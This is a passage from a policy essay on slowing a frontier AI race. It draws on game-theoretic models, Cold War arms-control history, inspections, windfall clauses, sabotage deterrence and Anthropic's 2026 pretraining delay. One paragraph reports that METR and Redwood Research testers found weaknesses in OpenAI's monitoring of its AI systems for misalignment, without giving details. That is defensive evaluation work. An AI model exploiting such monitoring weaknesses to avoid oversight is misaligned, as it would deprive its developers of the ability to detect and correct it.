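Better inspections cost more, and neither country will spend more on them than it gains from the agreement. In the example, this limits the discovery rate to about 5.6 percent a month, so the agreement can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of inspections extends that to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If each country needs two months to restart its program after discovering a breach, the agreement can last only until month 10.9.

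Countries that are more evenly matched have less time. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement would be possible at the original cost of inspections.

Gan suggests that both countries commit to doing the same amount of safety research. This would make the pause more valuable and extend the agreement to month 25.5. Limiting the growth of computing power should help too, since the agreement lasts only until month 10.9 if that power doubles every three months. A cap on research computing would not provide this protection if companies could keep buying chips for customers.

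The dates depend on payoffs that Gan invented. The calculation also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive success, although in the example a follower that did so would still reach the final stage of AI development after the leader. The warning that a growing stock of chips shortens the time to respond is more reliable than the dates. A five-year pause, such as the one the AI Futures Project proposes for the United States and China in its Plan A, would have to deal with that growth.

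The risk of getting caught also deters cheating only if the other country would respond. In Gan's more dangerous scenario, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so the follower has little to fear from getting caught. Safety research gradually makes the threat to restart believable, but at the original cost of inspections, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

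Even when deterrence works in theory, it may offer little protection against a government that risks cheating anyway. At the start of the pause in the main example, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a follower in time to deter it from cheating, so a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Gan counts the resources that inspections use but not the secrets they reveal, so countries may accept less inspection than the model allows.

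### Evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access like an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting a team of them, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei wrote that evaluators had begun work by November. Because they can see an AI model before its release, they could shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model if they are allowed to tell rivals what they find.

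Some AI companies have already given outsiders this kind of access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluation group METR test internal models and review confidential evidence for its first report on frontier risks, though the companies had a say in how METR used that evidence. In October METR reported that one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its AI systems for misalignment. They found several new weaknesses. A company can fix such weaknesses once it knows about them, but until it does, an attacker who obtained the findings could exploit them.

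Evaluators may also learn training methods, research plans and details of unreleased products. If they work for several companies in turn, each company has to trust them not to pass its secrets to the others. A company that controls what they publish protects its secrets but gives its rivals less assurance that it is complying. The evaluators could instead report only whether the company is keeping to an agreed limit, much as the sensor at Votkinsk reported only whether a missile was banned.

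That solution works only if rivals trust the evaluators. Coe and Vaynman note that independent inspectors could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security. But each side must believe that the inspectors will report cheating and won't leak anything else. After the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, Saddam had good reason to doubt that they would keep his secrets.

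### Computing reports and data centers

Reports of computing use would show how many chips a company has and how it divides them among customers, safety work and research on more capable models. A computing cap depends on these figures, but they don't show how much progress researchers get from each chip. Detailed figures could also help rivals estimate the size of the company's next model, its sales and the research it is prioritizing. Auditors could see all the details and publish only the totals or whether the company is under the cap.

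Checks on data centers would test whether such reports are true. Under Plan A, as Gan summarizes it, the United States and China would each declare their computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and developers could train models only in audited centers.

Data centers are a mixed case by Coe and Vaynman's standards. The largest are easy to find, and private companies own most of the American ones, so inspectors could count many of the chips without entering military bases. But the same chips can serve customers one day and train a new model the next. To learn how the chips are being used, inspectors would have to get closer to customers' data and to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

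Inspectors would also learn how a data center gets its power and how well its owner protects it. That information could help an attacker, and Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to enforce AI agreements by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centers. A government might therefore refuse inspections even if it intended to comply with the agreement.

An AI agreement could start with commercial data centers and leave military ones out. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran made a similar compromise. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They defend the omission by arguing that Iran might have rejected inspections that could help the United States choose targets. The same compromise would be riskier for AI if a military data center were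 large enough to train a frontier model.

No two rival governments have tried any of these checks on frontier AI. METR's evaluators have worked with companies that agreed to admit them, but nobody knows whether the US or Chinese government would accept the other's inspectors. The two governments also haven't jointly tested a device that could show whether a data center is training a new model without revealing the model.

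Rival countries could try these methods before agreeing on any limit. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, two years before treaties limiting the size of underground tests came into force. The United States and China could run a similar trial at one commercial data center in each country, using a model that both had already made public.

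## Changing what winning and cheating are worth

Inspection deters cheating by making a rival more likely to respond in time. The probability needed to deter cheating depends on the payoffs, which rivals can also change. In the earlier example, a developer gets 10 if it keeps an agreement, 16 if it cheats successfully, and 4 if it cheats and its rival responds in time. The next table changes these payoffs by 3, one at a time.

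| Change | Keeping the agreement | Cheating successfully | Cheating and getting caught in time | Chance of a timely response needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16 | 4 | 50% |
| A reward for restraint, which ends if the developer cheats | 13 | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| A smaller gain from a decisive lead | 10 | 13 | 4 | 33% |
| A penalty for getting caught | 10 | 16 | 1 | 40% |

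The reward has the largest effect, but someone has to pay it to every developer that complies, for as long as the agreement lasts. A penalty costs nothing if the threat of it is enough to make developers comply. Governments have used both to limit nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the more radical step of stopping countries from owning the means of making a bomb.

### Taking the dangerous step out of national hands

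In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a government-owned power company. Robert Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them. Their plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security if countries ran power reactors and merely promised not to build bombs. A reactor that generates power also makes plutonium, which can go into a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what each country intended to do with its plutonium.

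They proposed an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own and run every dangerous step. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, operate the plants that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive tracers.

International ownership would make violations much easier to recognize. If only the Authority could mine uranium, a mine run by anyone else would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge intentions. The consultants also expected the Authority to attract better scientists than a police force, because its staff would develop the technology as well as guard it. An agency that led the field would notice new ways of cheating sooner.

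The plan would also reduce what a country could gain by cheating. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. Its guards could not stop a host country's army from seizing a plant, but the other countries would have similar plants on their own soil, so they would not fall behind.

But each plant also gave its host a shortcut to a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States in the talks that followed, estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but 12 months if it seized a plant, and less if it had prepared in secret. The consultants hoped to reduce this danger by "denaturing" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says that this is not technically possible, though experts at the time believed it was.

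### Why the leader and the laggard wanted different sequences

Baruch presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The UN Charter let any of the five great powers veto such penalties, so he proposed that no country could use its veto to escape punishment for atomic violations. The consultants had avoided the veto question. Their plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes.

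Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on making, possessing or using atomic weapons. The two plans put the steps in nearly opposite orders.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's, and takes control of them | Countries destroy their atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
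| Later steps | The Authority takes over dangerous plants; once controls and punishments work, the United States gives up its bombs | Countries work out how to make sure that everyone obeys the ban |
| Veto over punishment | No | Yes |
| If the agreement collapses halfway | The United States still has its bombs and knows where the Soviet uranium is | The United States has no bombs, and the Soviet Union may have a secret program that nobody has inspected |

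Each side's plan required the other to give up its main advantage first, which was bombs for the United States and secrecy about its resources and progress for the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the American order of steps as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could leave without losing much. The consultants had themselves pointed out that dangerous plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition, so a breakdown at any time would leave the country "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This reassured Americans but gave the Soviets a reason to refuse the plan.

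According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, Soviet negotiators argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to force its plan on other countries. The Americans had an equally good reason to reject the order of steps Gromyko proposed, since they would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building a bomb.

In principle, the exchange could have been more even. The United States could have stopped making new bombs while the Authority surveyed Soviet uranium, so that both sides gave up something early. Acheson's committee had left open when American production would stop. But even with a freeze, the United States would have kept its existing bombs while the Soviet Union had none.

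The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than the order of the steps. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the only real penalty for a great power was the threat of war. Other governments could make that threat with or without a vote.

In December the commission voted 10 to 0 for a report that included Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

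A better sequence might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and that there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail. The consultants had expected the American monopoly on the bomb to end within five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested one after little more than three.

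Some people have proposed a single international project to develop superintelligence. As with the Authority's mines, violations would be easier to recognize, because any other very large training run would break the rules whatever its purpose. But American companies would have to give up their lead and China would have to reveal its data centers, so the two governments would have the same argument about who goes first.

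### Paying countries to go without

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognized five nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and let them keep their weapons for the time being. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of their civil nuclear plants. In return, they could get help with civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

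The United States also gave its allies a reward that the treaty did not mention, by protecting them with its own nuclear weapons. With that protection, a country such as West Germany or Japan gave up less by not building a bomb. The United States could also threaten to withdraw its support, which helped it press South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret work on nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and about 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined in 1991. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined and gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

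The treaty deserves only part of the credit. Many members never wanted a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence that the rewards worked, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about shallow agreements would suggest. The treaty probably mattered most to undecided countries, because each could more safely go without a bomb if its neighbors did the same and inspectors verified it.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. A government that thinks its survival depends on these weapons will not forgo them for a reward unless the reward also makes that government safer.

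A reward for complying can also make cheating easier. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India did not violate the NPT, because it was not a member, but any member that receives civil nuclear technology also gets closer to a bomb. The technology makes compliance more valuable, but it also leaves other countries less time to respond if the member cheats.

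North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The United States had offered a further incentive in 1994, promising fuel oil and two power reactors in exchange for a freeze on plutonium production. That deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of running a secret program to enrich uranium. By then the reactors were years behind schedule, and nobody ever finished them. An incentive can fail because the recipient cheats or because the side offering it is slow to deliver, and each side can blame the other.

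The other lasting complaint is that the treaty's obligations are unequal. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them as soon as they joined, while the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline. Indian officials called this "nuclear apartheid". The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals by more than four-fifths from the Cold War peak, but they still have thousands of weapons each. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it.

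Even so, the members of the NPT agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. Countries that are behind may accept an unequal agreement if they get something valuable straight away, which the Baruch Plan did not offer the Soviet Union. A similar bargain on AI might give countries access to the most capable models if they agreed not to develop their own. But a model good enough to be an attractive reward could also help its recipient do AI research, much as a reactor can help its owner make plutonium.

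### An open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to prevent a nuclear arms race by removing secrecy. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and President Roosevelt in August, a year before the first atomic bombs fell, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and start negotiating international control. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he called for a complete exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security". Zaidi and Dafoe note that he did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to existing facilities.

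Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea that September, in the same document in which they agreed they might use the bomb against Japan. They also called for inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. In 1950 Bohr made his case in an open letter to the United Nations that called for "an open world".

Soviet spies had already penetrated the bomb project, so secrecy hid less from Stalin than Roosevelt and Churchill believed. Telling him openly might have reduced his suspicion, but it would not have made the two countries equal, because the American monopoly rested on physical plants as well as knowledge, as Barnard and colleagues pointed out two years later. Acheson's committee thought the first information the United States would need to disclose might save a capable rival up to a year of a five-year program.

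Gan reaches a conclusion about AI companies that is close to Bohr's. In the model, both of the forces that make three labs race disappear if the labs must publish everything they learn about making AI more capable as soon as they learn it.

1. **The contest disappears.** Every lab works from the same findings, so no lab can get ahead of the others by doing more research.
2. **The hazard externality disappears.** A lab with private findings can reach its goal a month earlier while adding only a third of the danger that would arise if all three labs sped up by a month. With shared findings, it can move its own date forward only by moving everyone's, so it brings on the whole of that danger.

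Each lab would therefore choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. No one would have to set a speed limit, because no lab would gain anything by going faster than the others.

In practice, publication would fall short of this ideal. If labs published three months late, a lab could stay up to three months ahead of its rivals, which in Gan's model would raise its chance of winning from 33 to about 39 percent. Labs would also be tempted to keep their best findings to themselves, and although inspectors can count chips, they have no good way to find an idea that a company has not written down.

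The greatest drawback of publication is that everyone else could read the findings too. If only American labs published, foreign rivals would close much of the American lead without doing the research themselves. If Chinese labs also published, the contest between the two countries might weaken as well, as Bohr had hoped openness would weaken the contest over the bomb. But publication would also help anyone who wanted to use a powerful AI to attack computer networks or design a weapon, and nobody could take a finding back. Gan's estimates include the risk that people lose control of AI but not the risk of deliberate misuse, so they make publication look safer than it would be.

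### Making victory worth less

Labs would also race less hard if coming first mattered less. Gan calculates that if a lead improved a lab's odds only half as much, a lab a year ahead of two tied rivals would win 44 percent of the time instead of 55. Racing labs would accept a month of delay if it cut the hazard by at least 4.5 percent, instead of requiring 8.3 percent. They would reduce the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

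That is close to what a common rule would achieve if it could delay AI by at most a year, and it requires no limit on research. Winning first would matter less if customers could easily switch to a better model released later. Governments could help by buying from several companies and making it easier for customers to move their data between AI systems. These measures would do little about military advantage, or about a lead that lets one AI system improve itself much faster than its rivals.

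In the model, halving the share of the labs' combined wealth that depends on winning has the same effect as halving the value of a lead. In the earlier example, three labs compete for a prize of 3 and each has a stake of 1. They could halve that share by agreeing to divide half of the prize equally, whoever won. If they gave part of the prize to outsiders instead, they would have to give away two-thirds of it, because their combined wealth would shrink too. Even if they divided the whole prize equally, the probability of catastrophe would still be 12 percent, because each lab would still ignore the danger to the others.

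Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed an agreement of this kind in 2020, called a windfall clause. AI companies would commit in advance to donate a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues added the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which teams cut safety to improve their chance of winning.

Suppose two equally matched firms value only their own success and know nothing about anyone's capabilities. In one case from the original model, they run a 50 percent risk of disaster. Now suppose the winner must donate two-thirds of a prize worth 1, and each firm values a donated dollar half as much as a dollar it keeps.

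| | No clause | Two-thirds donated |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the winner if there is no disaster | 1 | 0.67 |
| Value to the loser if there is no disaster | 0 | 0.33 |
| Risk of disaster | 50% | 0% |
| Expected payoff for each firm | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The clause works because the loser also benefits from the donation, which makes losing safely much better than a disaster. If the firms cared nothing about the good causes, they would take the same risks as before in this model, because winning would be worth less but they would also have less to lose in a disaster. In Gan's model, even a donation that the labs considered worthless would slow them down, since each lab also has a business to protect.

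Each firm might worry about signing if its rivals have not. Bova and colleagues propose to solve this by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. They find that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead.

The harder problem is getting the winner to pay. It would gain by refusing, and Bova and colleagues note that it might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Companies could reduce this risk by exchanging shares before the race is decided, so that nobody has to collect a donation afterwards, but this would still depend on courts the winner could not ignore. Profit-sharing also suits companies better than rival states, because revenue is easier to divide than military superiority.

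### Sanctions against a cheater

Sanctions reduce what a country gains from cheating once others discover the breach. They work only if other countries are willing to impose and maintain them, and those countries often want something else from the cheater.

During the 1980s the United States kept sending aid to Pakistan despite evidence of its nuclear weapons program, because Pakistan was helping it resist the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. The United States cut off most aid in 1990, after Soviet troops had left. It imposed new sanctions when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but lifted most of them in 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help again after the September 11 attacks.

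North Korea has faced UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006, and it had carried out five more by 2017. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. Baruch had wanted to rule out such vetoes.

Sanctions would be an even weaker threat against a country that tried to gain a decisive lead in AI. They usually take years to do serious damage, whereas Aschenbrenner assumes in his argument about breakout that a few months could settle the race. The cheater would also probably be the United States or China. Both can veto Security Council sanctions, and both have trading partners that would find it costly to punish them.

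### Deterrence by sabotage

A faster response would be to stop the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed that states deter any rival's bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A state could start by spying and covertly interfering with the training of an AI model. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on power supplies or, as a last resort, bomb data centers.

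Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas sabotage would have to stop a project before it succeeded. If sabotage were likely to work, the project would be a poor investment, and neither side would have to trust the other or sign a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the superpowers were already in this position.

Katzke and Futerman give a similar reason why a rival might attack. If superintelligence would let its owner overcome another country's nuclear deterrent, that country would see the project as a threat to its survival. It might risk a limited strike on data centers or chip factories, especially if it thought it could avoid a wider war. Katzke and Futerman see such a strike as a danger of racing, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to use the threat of one deliberately.

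**Detection.** A rival must know when a project has become a bid for superintelligence, and it cannot tell this from satellite photographs of a data center. False alarms are also likely, since analysts who judge a project by what it could do may repeat the mistakes of the missile gap. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would probably be too large to hide. Their reply works well for a crash program in new buildings, but less well for a company that improves its software on chips it already uses.

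**Escalation.** A strike on a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Even a cyberattack on the data center's power supply might cut off electricity to hospitals and homes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, and that they build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Both measures would limit the damage if the attacker were careful, but the country under attack still might not realize that the strike was limited.

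**Credibility.** Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear power to stop work that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone could stop a project. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a government would be most likely to attack if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

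By then there might be little time left to stop it, so a government would have to choose between attacking early, on weak evidence, and attacking late, when sabotage might fail. A rival that believes superintelligence would be decisive is more likely to carry out its threat, but the same belief makes a developer more willing to risk an attack.

The threat of sabotage also gives a developer more reason to hide its data centers and refuse inspectors. Sabotage may be a plausible last resort against a large, visible project, but a government that relies on it from the start will find it harder to agree on inspections.

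### Restraint costs more when the technology earns money

AI is much more profitable in ordinary use than nuclear technology was when governments first tried to control it. Barnard and colleagues wrote in 1946 that uranium and thorium had "only a restricted commercial significance", so an international agency could have taken over the mines without disrupting much of the world economy. Taking over the most advanced AI chips would disrupt companies in almost every industry.

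*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points, including military value, ease of verification and the availability of substitutes. Dasdan judges that AI is harder to control on most of them, and that the greatest obstacle is that nobody can separate its economic uses from its military ones. Companies would still develop AI for profit if governments gave up military competition, and governments would still want it for defense even if companies wanted to slow down. The comparison rests on Dasdan's judgment rather than measurements, but the economic difference between AI and these weapons is hard to dispute.

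It also makes paying for restraint more expensive. Suppose that keeping the agreement in the example at the start costs a developer 3 in lost sales. Compliance is then worth 7 instead of 10, and deterring cheating requires a 75 percent chance of a timely response, up from 50 percent. A reward of 3 would only bring the required chance back to 50 percent. The NPT could reward countries with nuclear power because they could have reactors without bombs. An AI agreement would need a similar way to let developers keep the profitable part of the technology while giving up the dangerous part.

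Katzke and Futerman think such a separation is possible. In their view, a state project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, so a country could give it up without losing much. That would be true of a secret government program. But in 2026, companies are approaching the same goal through a series of products, and each new model earns some of the money that pays for the next.

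How much money restraint costs companies therefore depends heavily on what an agreement limits. A limit on research computing mainly delays income from future models, because companies can keep selling their existing ones. A limit on what companies may sell would cost them money immediately, so they would need a much larger reward, or face a much more reliable threat, to comply.

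## Moving first alone, and binding everyone

A developer can hold back before everyone accepts a limit, invite its rivals to do the same, and return to its old pace if they refuse. Governments tried this several times during the Cold War, and in 2026 Anthropic began to try it with AI. This first step requires no negotiation, but it reduces the danger only a little unless others follow.

### Why a rival might respond

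In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for two hostile powers to reverse an arms race without signing anything. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to reciprocate however it chooses. If it does, the next concession can be larger. If it takes advantage instead, the first side resists just enough to keep it from gaining, then tries again. Osgood wanted a series of steps because a suspicious rival would dismiss a single one as a trick. No step was to weaken a country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. He called the method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

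The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied reciprocity by inviting experts to submit computer programs to two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which he describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). In each round, two programs got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move, won both tournaments. It never outscores its opponent in a match, but it won overall because it cooperated with so many of the other programs. With these payoffs, a program can't gain by defecting against tit-for-tat if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds.

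Tit-for-tat is less useful to rivals who are already racing. Two players who both use it and start by defecting will never stop, because each keeps copying the other. If one mistakes a cooperative move for a hostile one, they can also take turns retaliating indefinitely.

Osgood's method supplies the missing first move. In Axelrod's game, a side stuck in mutual defection could cooperate for two rounds to see whether its rival copies it. It loses 2 points if the rival doesn't, and gains 19 if the rival does and ten rounds of mutual cooperation follow. So the attempt is worthwhile if the rival has at least about a 10 percent chance of responding. If the side lost 10 points in each unanswered round instead of 1, that chance would have to be at least 67 percent, so the first steps should be small.

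### First steps in the Cold War

**The test moratorium, 1958–61.** In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so the offer looked like propaganda. The Western powers kept testing, and the Soviets soon resumed. But in August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did too, and all three countries stopped after two last Soviet tests in early November. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors.

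The testing moratorium weakened before it collapsed. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Soviet leaders prepared a new series in secret, announced it at the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and started almost at once. They held more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but waited until April 1962 to test in the atmosphere. Each side could see that the other had stopped testing, but not whether it was preparing to start again. In March 1962 President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

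On 10 June 1963 Kennedy said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Other countries could detect a test without inspectors. The United States also gave up little by making the promise, since it had finished a series of atmospheric tests the previous November. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, the Soviet government stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts, and the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty eight weeks later. *The Kennedy Experiment*, a 1967 article by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, lists further gestures that each side matched. The speech was not the only reason for this cooperation, because Khrushchev had agreed to receive American and British negotiators shortly before it, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders.

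In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered American stocks destroyed. The Soviet Union then joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly broke it. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet weapons program, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. The United States gave up little and got a matching promise in return, but neither side could check the other's laboratories.

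After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control thousands of short-range Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The START treaty, by contrast, had taken nine years to negotiate. Acting so quickly left the cuts without inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises.

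The initiatives of 1963 and 1991 succeeded with steps that required little sacrifice and were visible and reversible. Kennedy could have resumed testing at any time. Bush gave up weapons that had lost most of their purpose when the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe dissolved. The navy could have put its stored warheads back on ships in a crisis, although the artillery shells were eliminated permanently. The cuts of 1991 were less visible than a halt in atmospheric testing, which is one reason doubts about them lasted.

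These qualities make it easier to go first, but they don't guarantee a response. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration wanted to continue testing and did, even though Gorbachev's step was also visible and reversible and he kept to it for 18 months. A first step can reassure a rival that already prefers mutual restraint, but it does little to persuade one that would rather keep going.

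### When only one lab holds back

AI labs might also slow down out of self-interest, rather than to return a favor, because a rival's restraint changes what is best for them. Gan estimates how much this would help if one of three racing labs committed to a slower pace and each of the others then chose the pace that suited it best. Without the commitment, each lab would spend 50 percent of its computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 75 percent.

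| Research share of the lab that holds back | Research share its rivals choose | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three held back this much | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Even in the last row, where one lab almost stops, most of the benefit comes from that lab's own systems. If its rivals had not slowed at all, the probability would still have fallen to about 61 percent.

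When one lab slows down, its rivals have reasons both to slow down and to speed up. Each rival is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a disaster. But if there are many labs, each rival's chance of winning also moves closer to even, where a little extra speed changes that chance the most.

Gan works out which effect is stronger when one of N labs that are level in the race slows down slightly. The others slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of each lab's existing business, and speed up if it is less. With two labs, the other always slows down. For the others to slow down, the prize must be more than three times the value of each lab's business with three labs, and more than eight times with four. Gan's example has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times each lab's business, so the other two don't respond when one lab slows down very slightly.

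These results probably understate what a first step can do. Labs in the model never change pace, so none can offer to slow down next month if a rival slows down today. Osgood's and Axelrod's methods depend on that kind of offer. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can watch and respond to each other, a leader could test its rival's intentions by giving up about 1.5 percent of its earnings.

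### Anthropic's first steps

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He also announced that the company had adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

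Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the delay slowed Anthropic by the full six weeks, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. But researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run is on hold. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four.

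Anthropic therefore gives up little by taking either step, and it can reverse both, but outsiders cannot easily see whether it has taken them. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs, and another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish their findings. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have seen it as a serious sacrifice, although other news could have moved the price.

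### The race to the top

Amodei expects a "race to the top", in which competitors copy Anthropic's practices to avoid losing staff and customers. Companies can also use safety methods that others publish. One company's first step can therefore prompt rivals to respond even if they feel no obligation to reciprocate.

There is some evidence that this works. When Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, as ABC News reported. But copying an evaluation program slows a rival only a little, whereas copying a delay means giving up some of the lead it is competing for. Staff and customers would have to care a great deal about pacing to outweigh that loss. Amodei accepts that competition also pushes companies to lower their standards, and that his strategy works to some extent even for a company that is not in front.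 Mowshowitz takes the second point as a reason for Anthropic not to race for first place, particularly if the industry's best practices are still far from good enough.

### Whether a call to slow down protects the leader

Anthropic was winning the race when it asked for limits, which makes some people suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that he puts his commercial ambitions first, since he was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. He also argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require other companies to adopt tests and audits it already carries out.

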